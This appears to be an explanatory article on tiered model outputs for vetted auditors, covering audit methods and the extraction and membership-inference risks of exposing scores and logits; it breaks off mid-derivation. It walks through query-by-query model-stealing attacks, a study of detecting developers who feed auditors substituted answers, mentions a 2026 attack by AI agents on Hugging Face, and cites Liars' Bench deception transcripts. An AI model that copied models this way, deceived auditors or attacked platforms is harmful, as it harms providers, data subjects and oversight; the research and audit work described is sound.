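# Giving vetted auditors richer model outputs than the public

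## What output tiers are and why they are proposed

An output tier is the level of detail that an AI model's provider includes in answers to one class of user. For example, a lender that screens loan applications with a model can tell an applicant only "approve" or "refuse", but give a regulator the same decision with the exact probability behind it and a breakdown of which parts of the application influenced it. Under an output-tier scheme, ordinary users and customers receive a public tier, while vetted regulators, auditors and safety researchers receive a richer auditor tier from the same model under an agreement.

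Outsiders can check a model more thoroughly when they see its probabilities as well as its decisions, but rivals and attackers can use the same probabilities to copy the model or to learn whose records it was trained on. A provider that sends everyone identical output must therefore either limit what auditors can check or make these attacks easier. Giving the richer outputs only to vetted auditors avoids this tradeoff, provided that the vetting works and the outputs don't leak.

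### How a model arrives at a score

Take a credit model that a lender built from past applications. It is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories). Each application consists of 20 features, such as income, years in the current job and number of missed payments. The model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the 20 products and adds a constant. The result, $z$, is the logit, a raw number that can be negative or positive and has no upper limit. The logistic function turns it into a probability:

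$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. The lender approves everyone with a higher probability, about half of applicants. Someone with a logit of 0.85 has a probability of 0.7006 and gets a loan. The model has 20 weights and a constant, 21 numbers in all.

Now take a language model behind an API (application programming interface, the channel through which customers' software sends queries and gets answers back). It too computes logits, but over far more categories. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words; Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, give the example of "computation", which a model might split into "com", "put" and "ation". At each position in its answer the model computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary, which typically runs to tens of thousands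 of tokens or more. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A sampling algorithm then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next position. The user can often set a "temperature" for this step. At temperature 0 the algorithm always picks the token with the highest logit, and higher temperatures make it more likely to pick lower-ranked tokens.

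Suppose a user asks, "Was the Eiffel Tower finished in 1889? Answer in one word." For the first token of its answer, the model assigns "Yes" a logit of 6.0, "No" 4.5 and "It" 3.0. Raising $e$ to those powers gives about 403, 90 and 20, and the rest of the vocabulary adds about 20 in total. The probability of "Yes" is 403/533, or 0.756. Providers usually report its logarithm, the log-probability, which here is −0.28. The probability of a long answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes too small to handle easily, so it is more convenient to add their logarithms.

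None of these numbers measures how often the model is right. A confidence score of 0.7 is a probability the model calculates, and someone has to test whether seven in ten answers with that score are correct.

### One query at each step

A provider can release output at several levels of detail between the bare answer and the full calculation. The table shows both example queries answered at each level, with invented figures.

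| Output | Credit model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Approve | "Yes" |
| Rounded score | Approve, 0.7 | "Yes", 0.8 |
| Top-k probabilities | Approve 0.7006 (k = 1) | "Yes" 0.756, "No" 0.169 (k = 2) |
| Full probabilities | Approve 0.7006, refuse 0.2994 | "Yes" 0.756, "No" 0.169, "It" 0.038, and a value for every other token, together 0.037 |
| Logits | 0.85 | 6.0, 4.5, 3.0, and a value for every other token |
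| Explanation | Income +0.90, missed payments −0.60, years in job +0.35, everything else +0.20 | A number for each word of the question, showing how far it raised or lowered the logit of "Yes" |

Each row up to the logits contains the information in the rows above it. Anyone who has the logits can compute the probabilities, discard all but the top few, round the rest and read off the most likely answer. Nobody can reverse these steps from a single reply, because rounding and discarding destroy information. A provider therefore needs only one model and one calculation, and produces the public tier by removing information from the auditor's reply.

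How much information each step adds depends on the model. The credit model has only two possible answers, so its top probability determines both the other probability and the logit. Three rows of the table therefore give the same information about the credit model, as long as nobody has rounded the figures. For the language model, each step adds information. A list of the top two tokens leaves out almost the entire vocabulary. Even the full list of probabilities shows only the differences between logits, not their common level, because adding 5 to every logit would leave each probability unchanged.

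Explanations fit the ladder less neatly. A provider cannot derive them from the logits of one query, so it must use the model's weights or run many more queries with altered inputs. It could also send a user an explanation without the score. Explanations are at the top here because they can reveal the model's weights. One common kind, the gradient, measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes, and for the logit of a logistic regression, the gradient is the list of weights.

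Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, set out a similar ordering for access to a trained model. The weakest is black-box access, in which an auditor chooses inputs and observes outputs. Access to log-probabilities is stronger, and access to the weights is stronger still, since anyone with the weights can compute the log-probabilities. They compare a black-box auditor to someone who can crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to someone who can also inspect every part. The ordering supports the idea of nested tiers, but black-box access is a broad class. It includes both a chatbot's text and a hiring tool's ratings of applicants, so a bare label and a numerical score fall into the same class. Anyone designing output tiers has to divide that class further.

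### Copying a model and probing its training data

Cen and Alur also point out a drawback of stronger access. Computing costs aside, it brings whoever has it closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch.

Model extraction means rebuilding a model, or part of it, from its answers to queries. An attacker who wants the credit model sends in applications, records the replies and looks for 21 numbers that would have produced them. This takes much less work with exact scores than with labels alone.

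Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. It is an ordinary engineering method that companies use to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. It becomes a form of copying when a customer collects a language model's answers and trains a competing model on them without permission. The copy can be useful even if its weights and design differ from the original's.

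In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as one person's financial details, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Models often give slightly more confident answers on records from their training than on new ones, and a detailed score can show the difference. If the lender trained its model only on people who had borrowed from it, the attacker learns from a positive result that this person was a customer. That person is harmed but has no say over what the provider returns, so the conflict involves more than a company's wish to keep its trade secrets.

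### From structured access to tiers of trust

The idea of giving different people different views of one model grew out of an argument about whether AI developers should publish their models at all. Publishing a model lets anyone study or misuse it, and keeping it entirely private prevents both. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued for a middle course in which the developer lets people use the model through a cloud service without giving them a file they can copy. He called this structured access, which he defined as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user that the developer builds by technical and often bureaucratic means.

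Shevlane divided the controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering the system or building their own version. The second group protects the first, because a copied model has none of the original's restrictions. He therefore treated copying mainly as a safety problem, although he acknowledged that developers also have commercial reasons to prevent it. The measures he listed for cloud services included query quotas, to limit model stealing, and tiered access for different types of actor.

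Shevlane left open how deeply outside researchers should be able to look, and sketched two arrangements. A researcher could upload an analysis tool for the developer to run on the model, and the developer would send back the results. Or the interface could grant deeper access to approved researchers who promise not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. A shorter companion piece, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, suggested special logins that would give researchers deeper access than commercial users have. It also named the trade-off between exposing a model's workings and protecting it from theft as an important area for research. An auditor tier is a special login of this kind that gives access to richer outputs.

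One of Shevlane's own arguments shows why such a tier is harder to run than it sounds. He preferred lending a tool to disclosing information because a developer can withdraw a tool, while recipients of information keep it and can pass it on. Richer outputs are information in this sense, so a provider that closes an auditor's account still cannot recall the logits the auditor has saved.

Structured access also lets the provider decide who sees what. Shevlane considered the objection that this concentrates power in commercial companies, and replied that governments could set the standards and require a minimum of access for outside researchers. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research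 group in Oxford, submitted a similar idea in June. In *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, Thornton, Schuett and colleagues (2023) wrote that independent researchers often lack the access they need. They proposed a secure "research API", run by the AI companies or by a third party, with "different access tiers based on trust". An external review board would help to limit leaks of intellectual property.

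NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) cites the GovAI tiers to support its view that APIs can reduce the security risks of outside access. It also concludes that security and privacy risks make it necessary to vet researchers before they see certain components. But the GovAI passage is brief, and its list of privileges for trusted auditors covers a model's architecture, its training data, the ability to fine-tune it (train it further) and several versions to compare, but not probabilities or logits. The passage supports tiers in principle but offers no guidance on how much output detail belongs in each.

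Bucknall and Trager came closer in October of the same year, effectively proposing an auditor tier without using the name. They reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access each kind of work requires, so that researchers could be given the minimum they need. They recommended that a research API include, among its core functions, the ability to view output logits, at least for sufficiently trusted researchers on sufficiently relevant projects.

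### What public users receive today

Public model outputs once included a fair amount of detail. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports that early APIs, such as the one for GPT-3, returned log-probabilities, while recent reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often return only text. Mason and Anand present this as an industry trend without surveying providers, but OpenAI's record, at least, is consistent with it.

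On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reports that log-probabilities have been missing from the company's reasoning models since the first one, o1-preview. But in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested the API found that GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 did return a log-probability for each token in the answer. GPT-5.1 would also list up to five candidates per position. GPT-5.2 and 5.4 produced a server error when a user asked for two or more, though a later post reports that a request for 20 had begun to work on GPT-5.4. One poster also quoted the error message they expected from some other GPT-5 models, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". These are customers' experiments, and they show that what the public tier returns can vary between models and over time, even for paying users.

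OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, a later flagship released on 3 September 2026, does not support log-probabilities or let users set the temperature. The entry gives no reason, so it is not evidence that OpenAI withdrew them to prevent copying. The entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which followed on 17 November, does not mention log-probabilities.

Output tiers can protect a model only if its provider has kept the weights private. Mason and Anand obtained the five most likely tokens and their log-probabilities for models from DeepSeek, Mistral, Meta, Alibaba and Google through Together.ai, which hosts models with published weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can use those weights to compute every output in the table above.

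OpenAI already sorts its customers by trust. Since August 2026, its Daybreak programme has had two levels for approved security specialists. Daybreak Blue gives access to general-purpose models for defensive work, while Daybreak Red requires separate approval and gives access to models trained for penetration testing and similar tasks. Approved life-science organisations can also use a specialised biology model, GPT-6 Rosalind. In each case, OpenAI describes the privilege as access to particular models for particular work. An auditor tier would need a similar application and approval process, but it would return more detail about the same model that the public uses.

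## Which outputs an audit needs

How much detail an auditor needs depends on the question. To check whether a lender approves men and women at similar rates, a regulator needs only the labels, because it can count approvals. It needs a score to see how narrowly the lender turned someone down.

To find the least detailed output that will work, the auditor can write down the quantity the audit is supposed to measure and see what goes into it. An approval rate, for example, is approvals divided by applicants, so calculating it requires only the model's labels, not its probabilities. Other questions can't be answered with any number of labels. When labels are enough, the auditor then works out how many queries a reliable answer takes. If that exceeds the query budget, richer outputs may reduce the number needed, but the auditor has to check that they still measure the same quantity.

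Bucknall and Trager's 2023 study drew on 66 safety papers and interviews with 12 AI researchers. People who evaluate models' behaviour said they could learn a lot by sending prompts and reading the replies, although statistically significant results were expensive to get that way. Robustness researchers, who study how models cope with unusual or hostile inputs, made more use of logits and probabilities, though only seven of the papers were about robustness. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model works inside, needed to inspect and alter its internals. Casper and colleagues went further in 2024, arguing that rigorous audits need more than black-box access (*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*).

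Bucknall and Trager recorded what researchers used and wanted. Two studies from 2026 instead measured how much an audit improves with each extra level of detail.

### Counting decisions or averaging scores

Suppose a regulator wants to estimate the lender's approval rate for women with a standard error of 0.01. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value when someone repeats the same sampling many times. The auditor draws applications at random, submits them and counts approvals. If $p$ is the true approval rate and $n$ the number of queries, the standard error is

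$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an approval rate of 50%, the auditor needs $0.25/0.01^2 = 2{,}500$ queries.

If the lender also returns scores, and these have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average score is $0.2/\sqrt{n}$, so the auditor needs only $0.04/0.01^2 = 400$ queries. Scores vary less than decisions because most scores fall in the middle, while a decision counts as either 0 or 1. To compare men with women, the auditor needs a sample of each, so the totals are 5,000 queries with labels and 800 with scores. The estimated gap between the groups then has a standard error of about 0.014.

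The saving is real, but the 800 queries measure the gap in average scores rather than the gap in approval rates. If the model gives every man a score of 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the average scores differ by only 0.02, yet the lender approves all of the men and none of the women. Average scores can also differ widely when approval rates are equal. Suppose half of the men score 0.95 and half 0.45, while half of the women score 0.55 and half 0.05. The lender approves half of each group, but the average scores are 0.70 and 0.30.

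A gap in scores is therefore only a proxy for a gap in decisions. The auditor can convert each score to a decision by applying the lender's cut-off of 0.5, but then needs 2,500 queries per group, the same as when counting approvals. Average scores are the right measure when the scores themselves have consequences, for instance when the lender also uses them to set interest rates.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

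An auditor doesn't have to fix the number of queries in advance. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026), the auditor submits one case at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is clear enough to decide whether the model complies. The regulator sets a tolerance $\delta$, here 0.05, and the model complies if the gap between two groups is at most $\delta$.

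With labels, the test works as follows. After $t$ queries, the auditor has seen $n_a$ people from group $a$, of whom the model approved $s_a$, and likewise $n_b$ and $s_b$ for group $b$. For any pair of true approval rates, $p_a$ and $p_b$, the likelihood of these results is a product with one factor for each group:

$$L_t = \prod_{g \in \{a,b\}} p_g^{s_g}\,(1-p_g)^{n_g-s_g}$$

The auditor finds the pair of rates that best fits the results among all pairs that break the tolerance, and the best-fitting pair among those that respect it. The test statistic is the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods:

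$$\Lambda_t = \log\frac{\max_{|p_a-p_b|>\delta} L_t}{\max_{|p_a-p_b|\le\delta} L_t}$$

The auditor declares a violation if the test statistic reaches 2.77 and accepts the model if it falls to −1.56. If neither happens within 4,000 queries or before the test cases run out, the auditor records the audit as inconclusive. The two limits correspond to nominal error rates of 5% and 20%, although Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim that the test achieves those rates exactly.

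Suppose the model has approved 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The best fit outside the tolerance is 0.60 and 0.40, and the best fit within it is 0.525 and 0.475. The statistic is 2.28, so even a 20-point gap is not yet enough for the auditor to declare a violation. If the same rates hold after 125 people from each group, the statistic is 2.84 and the auditor declares one.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried the test on neural networks that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They compared men with women in two datasets, one from the 2018 American Community Survey (ACS) in California and an older benchmark called Adult. For each dataset, they audited a carefully trained model and one trained only briefly. They measured two kinds of gap. Statistical parity compares how often the model predicts a high income for each group. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among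 people who actually have a high income, so it also requires the true answer for every test case. The table gives the mean number of queries over 20 runs.

| Measure | Dataset and model | True gap | Labels | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | ACS, careful training | 0.092 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Statistical parity | ACS, brief training | 0.089 | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 |
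| Statistical parity | Adult, careful training | 0.172 | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Statistical parity | Adult, brief training | 0.171 | 215 | 114 | 75 |
| Equal opportunity | ACS, careful training | 0.020 | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329, inconclusive |
| Equal opportunity | ACS, brief training | 0.009 | 1,257 | 550 | 2,829, inconclusive |
| Equal opportunity | Adult, careful training | 0.075 | 2,751, inconclusive | 2,757, inconclusive | 2,512, inconclusive |
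| Equal opportunity | Adult, brief training | 0.082 | 2,492, inconclusive | 3,045, inconclusive | 2,717, inconclusive |

For statistical parity, logits cut the number of queries to about a third. Scores halved it on Adult but made almost no difference on ACS. For equal opportunity on ACS, scores cut the number of queries by more than half, but logits usually kept the test from reaching a verdict, though it usually reached one without them. Neither scores nor logits helped for equal opportunity on Adult, where the gap was only slightly above the tolerance. Individual runs also varied a lot. The first figure in the table, 2,349, has a standard deviation of 1,345.

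The score and logit tests in this study compare group averages, so they are proxies of the kind described above. For logits, there is also no single gap that corresponds to a 5-point gap in approvals. Raising a logit from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 4 to 5 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore used a separate tolerance for logits, and how quickly a logit test finishes depends partly on the tolerance the auditor chooses.

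Labels were sufficient when the auditor could collect enough of them. On ACS, the early-stopping test with labels detected the statistical-parity violation in 75% of runs for one model and 70% for the other, and the remaining runs were inconclusive. An auditor who used all 4,000 queries was right in 100% and 95% of runs. For equal opportunity on Adult, early stopping reached the right verdict in only 20% and 30% of runs, whereas querying all 3,362 available cases gave a definite answer because it measured the gap in the whole pool. Pitsiorlas and colleagues report these success rates only for labels, so it is unclear how reliable the faster logit tests were. For an audit of approval rates, a larger query budget is a safer request than logits.

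### Access, data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat this kind of exchange as a general problem. They argue that the debate over model access has neglected auditors' need for data and computing power. All three can be scarce in practice. They cite the only outside investigation of the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

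The framework describes how to run a controlled experiment. The researcher picks a quantity to measure, such as the gap in approval rates between two groups, and a way to grade the auditor's answer. The auditor is a "probe", a small neural network that estimates this quantity from whatever the audited model returns. The researcher trains the probe on examples with known answers and tests it on new ones, then repeats this for every combination of access, data (the number of queries or transcripts) and computing power (the number of parameters in the probe). Combinations that give equally good results lie on the same curve. If a curve includes both a combination with much access and little data and one with little access and much data, an auditor can substitute one for the other.

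Access starts with the label or the text of a reply. The next level adds the logit or log-probabilities, and the levels after that add hidden layers, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes between input and output. Hidden layers are internals of the model, not outputs, which range from a label to an explanation. The results therefore show both what richer outputs add and where outputs stop being enough. Charnock and colleagues, also in 2026, proposed a broader classification of access that includes training data and the time allowed.

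The first of three tasks was to estimate a gap in approval rates. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data with five input features to have gaps of different sizes. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries with their answers. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Going from labels to the first hidden layer reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, and a large probe with 100 queries was already quite accurate with labels alone.

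This result is consistent with the large savings from logits in the other study, because the two studies measured different things. Goyal and colleagues graded every probe on the gap in decisions, whatever outputs it received, while Pitsiorlas and colleagues used the logit test to check for a gap in logits. When the target stays fixed, richer outputs do little to help an auditor estimate a quantity that can be counted directly.

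### Catching a false answer

Labels are much less useful when the auditor suspects the developer of cheating. In the second task, the auditor submits one input and the developer secretly returns the model's response to a different one. A lender could hide a refusal this way by returning the result for a similar applicant whom the model approves.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task and made the substitutions hard to spot. They took each false response from an input with the opposite decision and a logit of about the same size, so an applicant with a logit of −0.85 would get the answer of someone near +0.85. Among the eligible inputs, they chose the one most similar to the original.

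The probes were graded by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen false response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose three false responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. They form nine pairs, and the false response has the higher score in seven, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks responses. The number of false alarms an auditor would face also depends on how rare cheating is and on the score at which the auditor makes an accusation.

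With labels alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data or computing power the probe had. An "approve" label doesn't show which application produced it. Adding the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08, averaged over all amounts of data and computing power. The last hidden layer added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first hidden layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains details of the application that later layers discard. More queries per model helped, up to about 100.

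An average of about 0.58 with the logit is better than guessing, but it would be weak evidence against a developer. How much the logit helps depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a trial version, Goyal and colleagues chose the nearest input with the opposite decision without matching the size of the logit. Those inputs had logits close to zero, so the probe could detect them almost perfectly from the logit.

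This result supports Casper and colleagues if black-box access means labels only, but it is weaker support if that access includes scores. Every false response in the experiment came from a genuine run of the model on the substitute input. Goyal and colleagues think a developer would find it harder to fake several consistent layers than to flip a label, but they did not test a developer who tried. The task also does not cover a provider that gives auditors a different model from the public's. Detecting that would require other tests.

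### Telling whether a reply is a lie

The third task used real language models, open-weight versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and dishonest replies. In the main setting, the model gets hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user asks whether a simple statement is true. When asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, a model instructed to deceive replied that it was a kind of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe had access to the user's question and the reply but not to the hidden instructions.

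The table shows the mean AUROC over the four models for the largest probe. Eight numbers, including the average and minimum, summarized the log-probabilities for each reply.

| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, log-probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

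With the hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts without it. Each further hidden layer added 0.01 or less. Log-probabilities, the richest outputs tested that an auditor tier could include without exposing internals, gave only part of the hidden layer's improvement. Their benefit also varied by model. With 3,000 transcripts, they raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88 on Mistral, but only from 0.925 to 0.932 on Gemma. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

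The figures for text alone probably understate what an auditor can do. The probe received each text as word frequencies compressed into 128 numbers, plus a measure of length, so it had no information about word order. It also couldn't look anything up. An auditor who knows that Bishkek is a city would catch that lie from the text.

Probes given hidden layers also did badly outside the setting they were trained on. With all the data and every layer, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new kinds. In one of the new settings, a user states a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question about a dangerous subject, and the model picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. The AUROC there was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Probes did best in this setting with log-probabilities and modestly worse as they received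 hidden layers. More training data made probes with hidden layers perform slightly worse on average, but not probes without them.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that these probes learned details specific to one kind of lie, including traces of the instruction to deceive. If so, a probe may look accurate because it detects the instruction. Some researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 hoped that auditors would one day be able to read truthfulness from a model's internals. The new results show that hidden layers contain useful information, but an auditor who relied on such a probe could miss lies that arise differently.

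The setup limits the conclusions in all three tasks. The first two used tiny classifiers and artificial data. The probes learned from hundreds or thousands of examples with known answers, which an auditor of a commercial model would rarely have. A real auditor could measure the approval gap by counting, without training a network. A different method might also get more out of the same outputs, so the scores are lower bounds on what each level of access allows. The differences between tasks are more informative than the exact figures. They support Bucknall and Trager's finding that access needs vary widely with the type of work, and they are evidence against using a single level of access for every audit.

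### When the probability is the question

Some audits measure the model's probabilities themselves, so the proxy problem doesn't arise. A calibration audit, for example, tests whether seven in ten answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. For the credit model, the auditor needs scores and repayment records. Scores rounded to one decimal place are usually enough, since the auditor would group similar scores anyway.

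Rounding does more harm in robustness tests, where the auditor alters an input slightly to see how the output changes. If each additional missed payment lowers the logit by 0.30, the probability for the applicant with a logit of 0.85 falls from 0.7006 to 0.634, then 0.562, then 0.488. An auditor who receives only labels sees "approve" twice more before the third missed payment changes the decision, while one who receives exact scores can see the trend after one query. Bucknall and Trager singled out logits and probabilities as particularly important for this kind of research.

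Another form of access is scoring, in which the user names a token and the provider returns its probability. Suppose an auditor wants to know how likely a language model is to begin its reply to a request for dangerous instructions with "Sure". The model nearly always refuses, and the true probability is 0.001. An auditor who can only read replies has to sample them at temperature 1 and count. Estimating the probability with a standard error of a tenth of its size takes about 100,000 replies, whereas scoring takes one query.

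A top-k list doesn't reliably solve this. If the list gives the five most likely tokens and "Sure" isn't among them, the auditor learns only that its probability is no higher than the fifth token's. Public APIs have offered little more than such lists. In August 2023, Bucknall and Trager found that OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for up to five tokens, while Anthropic's and Google's returned none. OpenAI has since returned short lists at best. The auditor needs only a single number, so a provider could supply it without releasing probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

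Even this exact number may be a proxy for what the auditor cares about. A reply that starts with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal, and a harmful reply can start with another word. The auditor can ask for the probability of a longer phrase, but will usually have to read some complete replies as well.

Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, requires scoring at every position. The auditor supplies a text of $T$ tokens and the provider returns the probability $p_t$ that the model gave to each one:

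$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

If a three-token text has log-probabilities of −0.28, −1.20 and −0.60, its perplexity is 2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens. To calculate this, the auditor needs log-probabilities for text the auditor supplies, so log-probabilities for the model's own replies aren't enough.

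### Audit questions and the outputs they need

The table lists the least detailed output that could answer each question, along with anything else the auditor needs.

| Audit question | Least detailed output | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model approve two groups at similar rates? | Label | About 2,500 queries per group for a standard error of 0.01 at 50% approval |
| Does it approve qualified people in both groups equally often? | Label | The true outcome for every test case, and enough qualified people in each group |
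| Does it give one group higher scores on average? | Confidence score | About 400 queries per group for a standard error of 0.01 if the standard deviation is 0.2 |
| Is a score of 0.7 right seven times in ten? | Rounded confidence score | The true outcomes |
| How close is a decision to changing when the input changes slightly? | Unrounded score or logit | Freedom to choose and alter the inputs |
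| How likely is a particular token? | Probability of the token the auditor names | A scoring function, since a top-k list may omit the token |
| How well does a language model predict a given text? | Log-probability of each token in that text | Scoring of text that the auditor supplies |
| Did the developer return the answer to a different input? | Logit, which gives weak evidence against a careful cheat | Hidden layers improve detection |
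| Is a reply a lie? | Text, if the auditor can check the facts | Otherwise log-probabilities help a little and one hidden layer helps more, but neither is reliable on new kinds of lie |
| How does the model arrive at its answers internally? | None of the outputs is enough | Access to inspect and alter the model's internals |

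## What each kind of output gives away

The number of queries an attack takes is a convenient measure of how much an output helps the attacker, because a provider can count, charge for and cap queries. For the credit model, a little algebra gives that number exactly.

### Solving for the credit model

Anyone who receives the credit model's exact probability, $p$, can turn it back into the logit, which is the sum of the 20 weighted features and a constant, $b$:

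$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{20}x_{20} + b$$

The attacker filled in the application and knows every $x$, and the reply gives the left-hand side, so only the weights and the constant are unknown. Each query adds one linear equation, and 21 equations are enough to find all 21 unknowns as long as no equation follows from the others.

The simplest plan is to submit one application and then 20 variants, each with a single feature changed. Suppose the first application gets a probability of 0.7006, or a logit of 0.85. With one more missed payment, the probability falls to 0.6341 and the logit to 0.55, so the weight on missed payments is −0.30. The other 19 variants give the remaining weights, and the first application then gives the constant.

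In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues introduced this attack and tried it on logistic regressions they had trained on public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies made the same decision as the originals on every input they tested. At Google's prices at the time, copying a model cost less than 10 cents. They also attacked Amazon's live service, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying one that predicted incomes took 1,485 queries, including those they used to work out how Amazon sorted numerical features into bins. It took 149 seconds and cost 15 cents.

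Rounding makes the equations inexact. If the lender reports two decimals, the two applications above get 0.70 and 0.63. Their logits are then 0.847 and 0.532, which gives a weight of −0.315 instead of −0.30. In this range, rounding can shift a weight by up to about 0.045, enough to hide a weight of 0.02. But the attacker can reduce the error by changing the input more. With ten more missed payments, the lender reports 0.10, which has a logit of −2.197. Dividing the difference from 0.847 by ten gives a weight of −0.304. This works best for scores near the middle of the range, since a probability above 0.995 is rounded to 1.00, which has no finite logit.

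Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern in models with more than two possible answers. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the attacker still did far better than with labels alone.

Scores can also reveal a model that has no weights to solve for, such as a decision tree. A decision tree puts each case through a series of questions and gives every case that reaches the same endpoint the same label and score. A score with several decimals therefore identifies the endpoint. By changing one feature at a time and watching for a new score, Tramèr and colleagues reconstructed a credit-risk tree with 26 endpoints on BigML, a machine-learning service. The attack took 1,150 queries when they could leave some features blank and 1,722 when they couldn't. Rounding scores to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on several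 other trees, because more endpoints then shared a score.

### Copying the model from labels

Without scores, the attacker has no equations to solve but can still search for the point where the decision flips. Suppose the applicant with a logit of 0.85 earns $60,000, and every $1,000 of income adds 0.015 to the logit. The attacker keeps the other answers fixed and tries incomes between zero and $100,000, each time halving the range in which "refuse" changes to "approve". After 20 halvings, the range is about 10 cents wide and shows that the decision changes at $3,333. With one more missed payment, the decision changes at $23,333, so a missed payment counts for as much as $20,000 of income.

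The attacker repeats the search for each of the other 18 features, changing one at a time. The 20 searches take 20 queries each, or about 400 in total, compared with 21 for exact scores. The attacker learns every weight relative to the weight on income, which is enough to reproduce all the lender's decisions. The attacker doesn't learn the scale of the scores. If the lender doubled all 20 weights and the constant, it would approve the same people, but the applicant's score would rise from 0.70 to 0.85.

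Tramèr and colleagues compared this kind of search, which Lowd and Meek published in 2005, with a method they called adaptive retraining, in which the attacker trains a rough copy on some labels, asks for more labels on the cases where the copy is least certain, and trains it again. The table gives average query counts. The percentages show how often the copy agreed with the original on test data, except for the 99% in the first row, which is for tested inputs generally.

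| Model | With exact scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two answers | 41, perfect copy | 2,050 with line searches, or 827 for over 99% agreement |
| Logistic regression, three or more answers | 260, perfect copy | 26,000, over 99.9% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410, over 99.9% | 108,200, about 99.2% |

Hiding the scores meant that copying a model took 20 to 100 times as many queries. Even so, 108,200 queries would have cost about $54 at Google's minimum price of $0.50 per thousand. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a label-only attack on a neural network would cost a customer less than paying for predictions. But an attacker with another motive, such as getting past a fraud detector, may be willing to pay more.

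All these counts assume the attacker can submit invented cases. Someone applying for a real loan usually can't send in 400 versions of the application, but a customer of a prediction API can. Auditors also need to submit invented cases, because robustness tests depend on altered inputs. An auditor account therefore provides both the free choice of inputs and the exact scores that make the 21-query attack possible.

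### The last layer of a language model

Nobody can copy a large language model by solving for its weights in this way. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that equation-solving attacks need one to four queries per parameter and that the attacker has to know the model's architecture. Language models have billions of parameters, and their layers combine in ways that the known methods for small networks can't handle. In 2024, however, two research groups showed that logits expose a language model's last layer.

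Before it chooses a token, the model condenses the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list, $g$, by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wg$$

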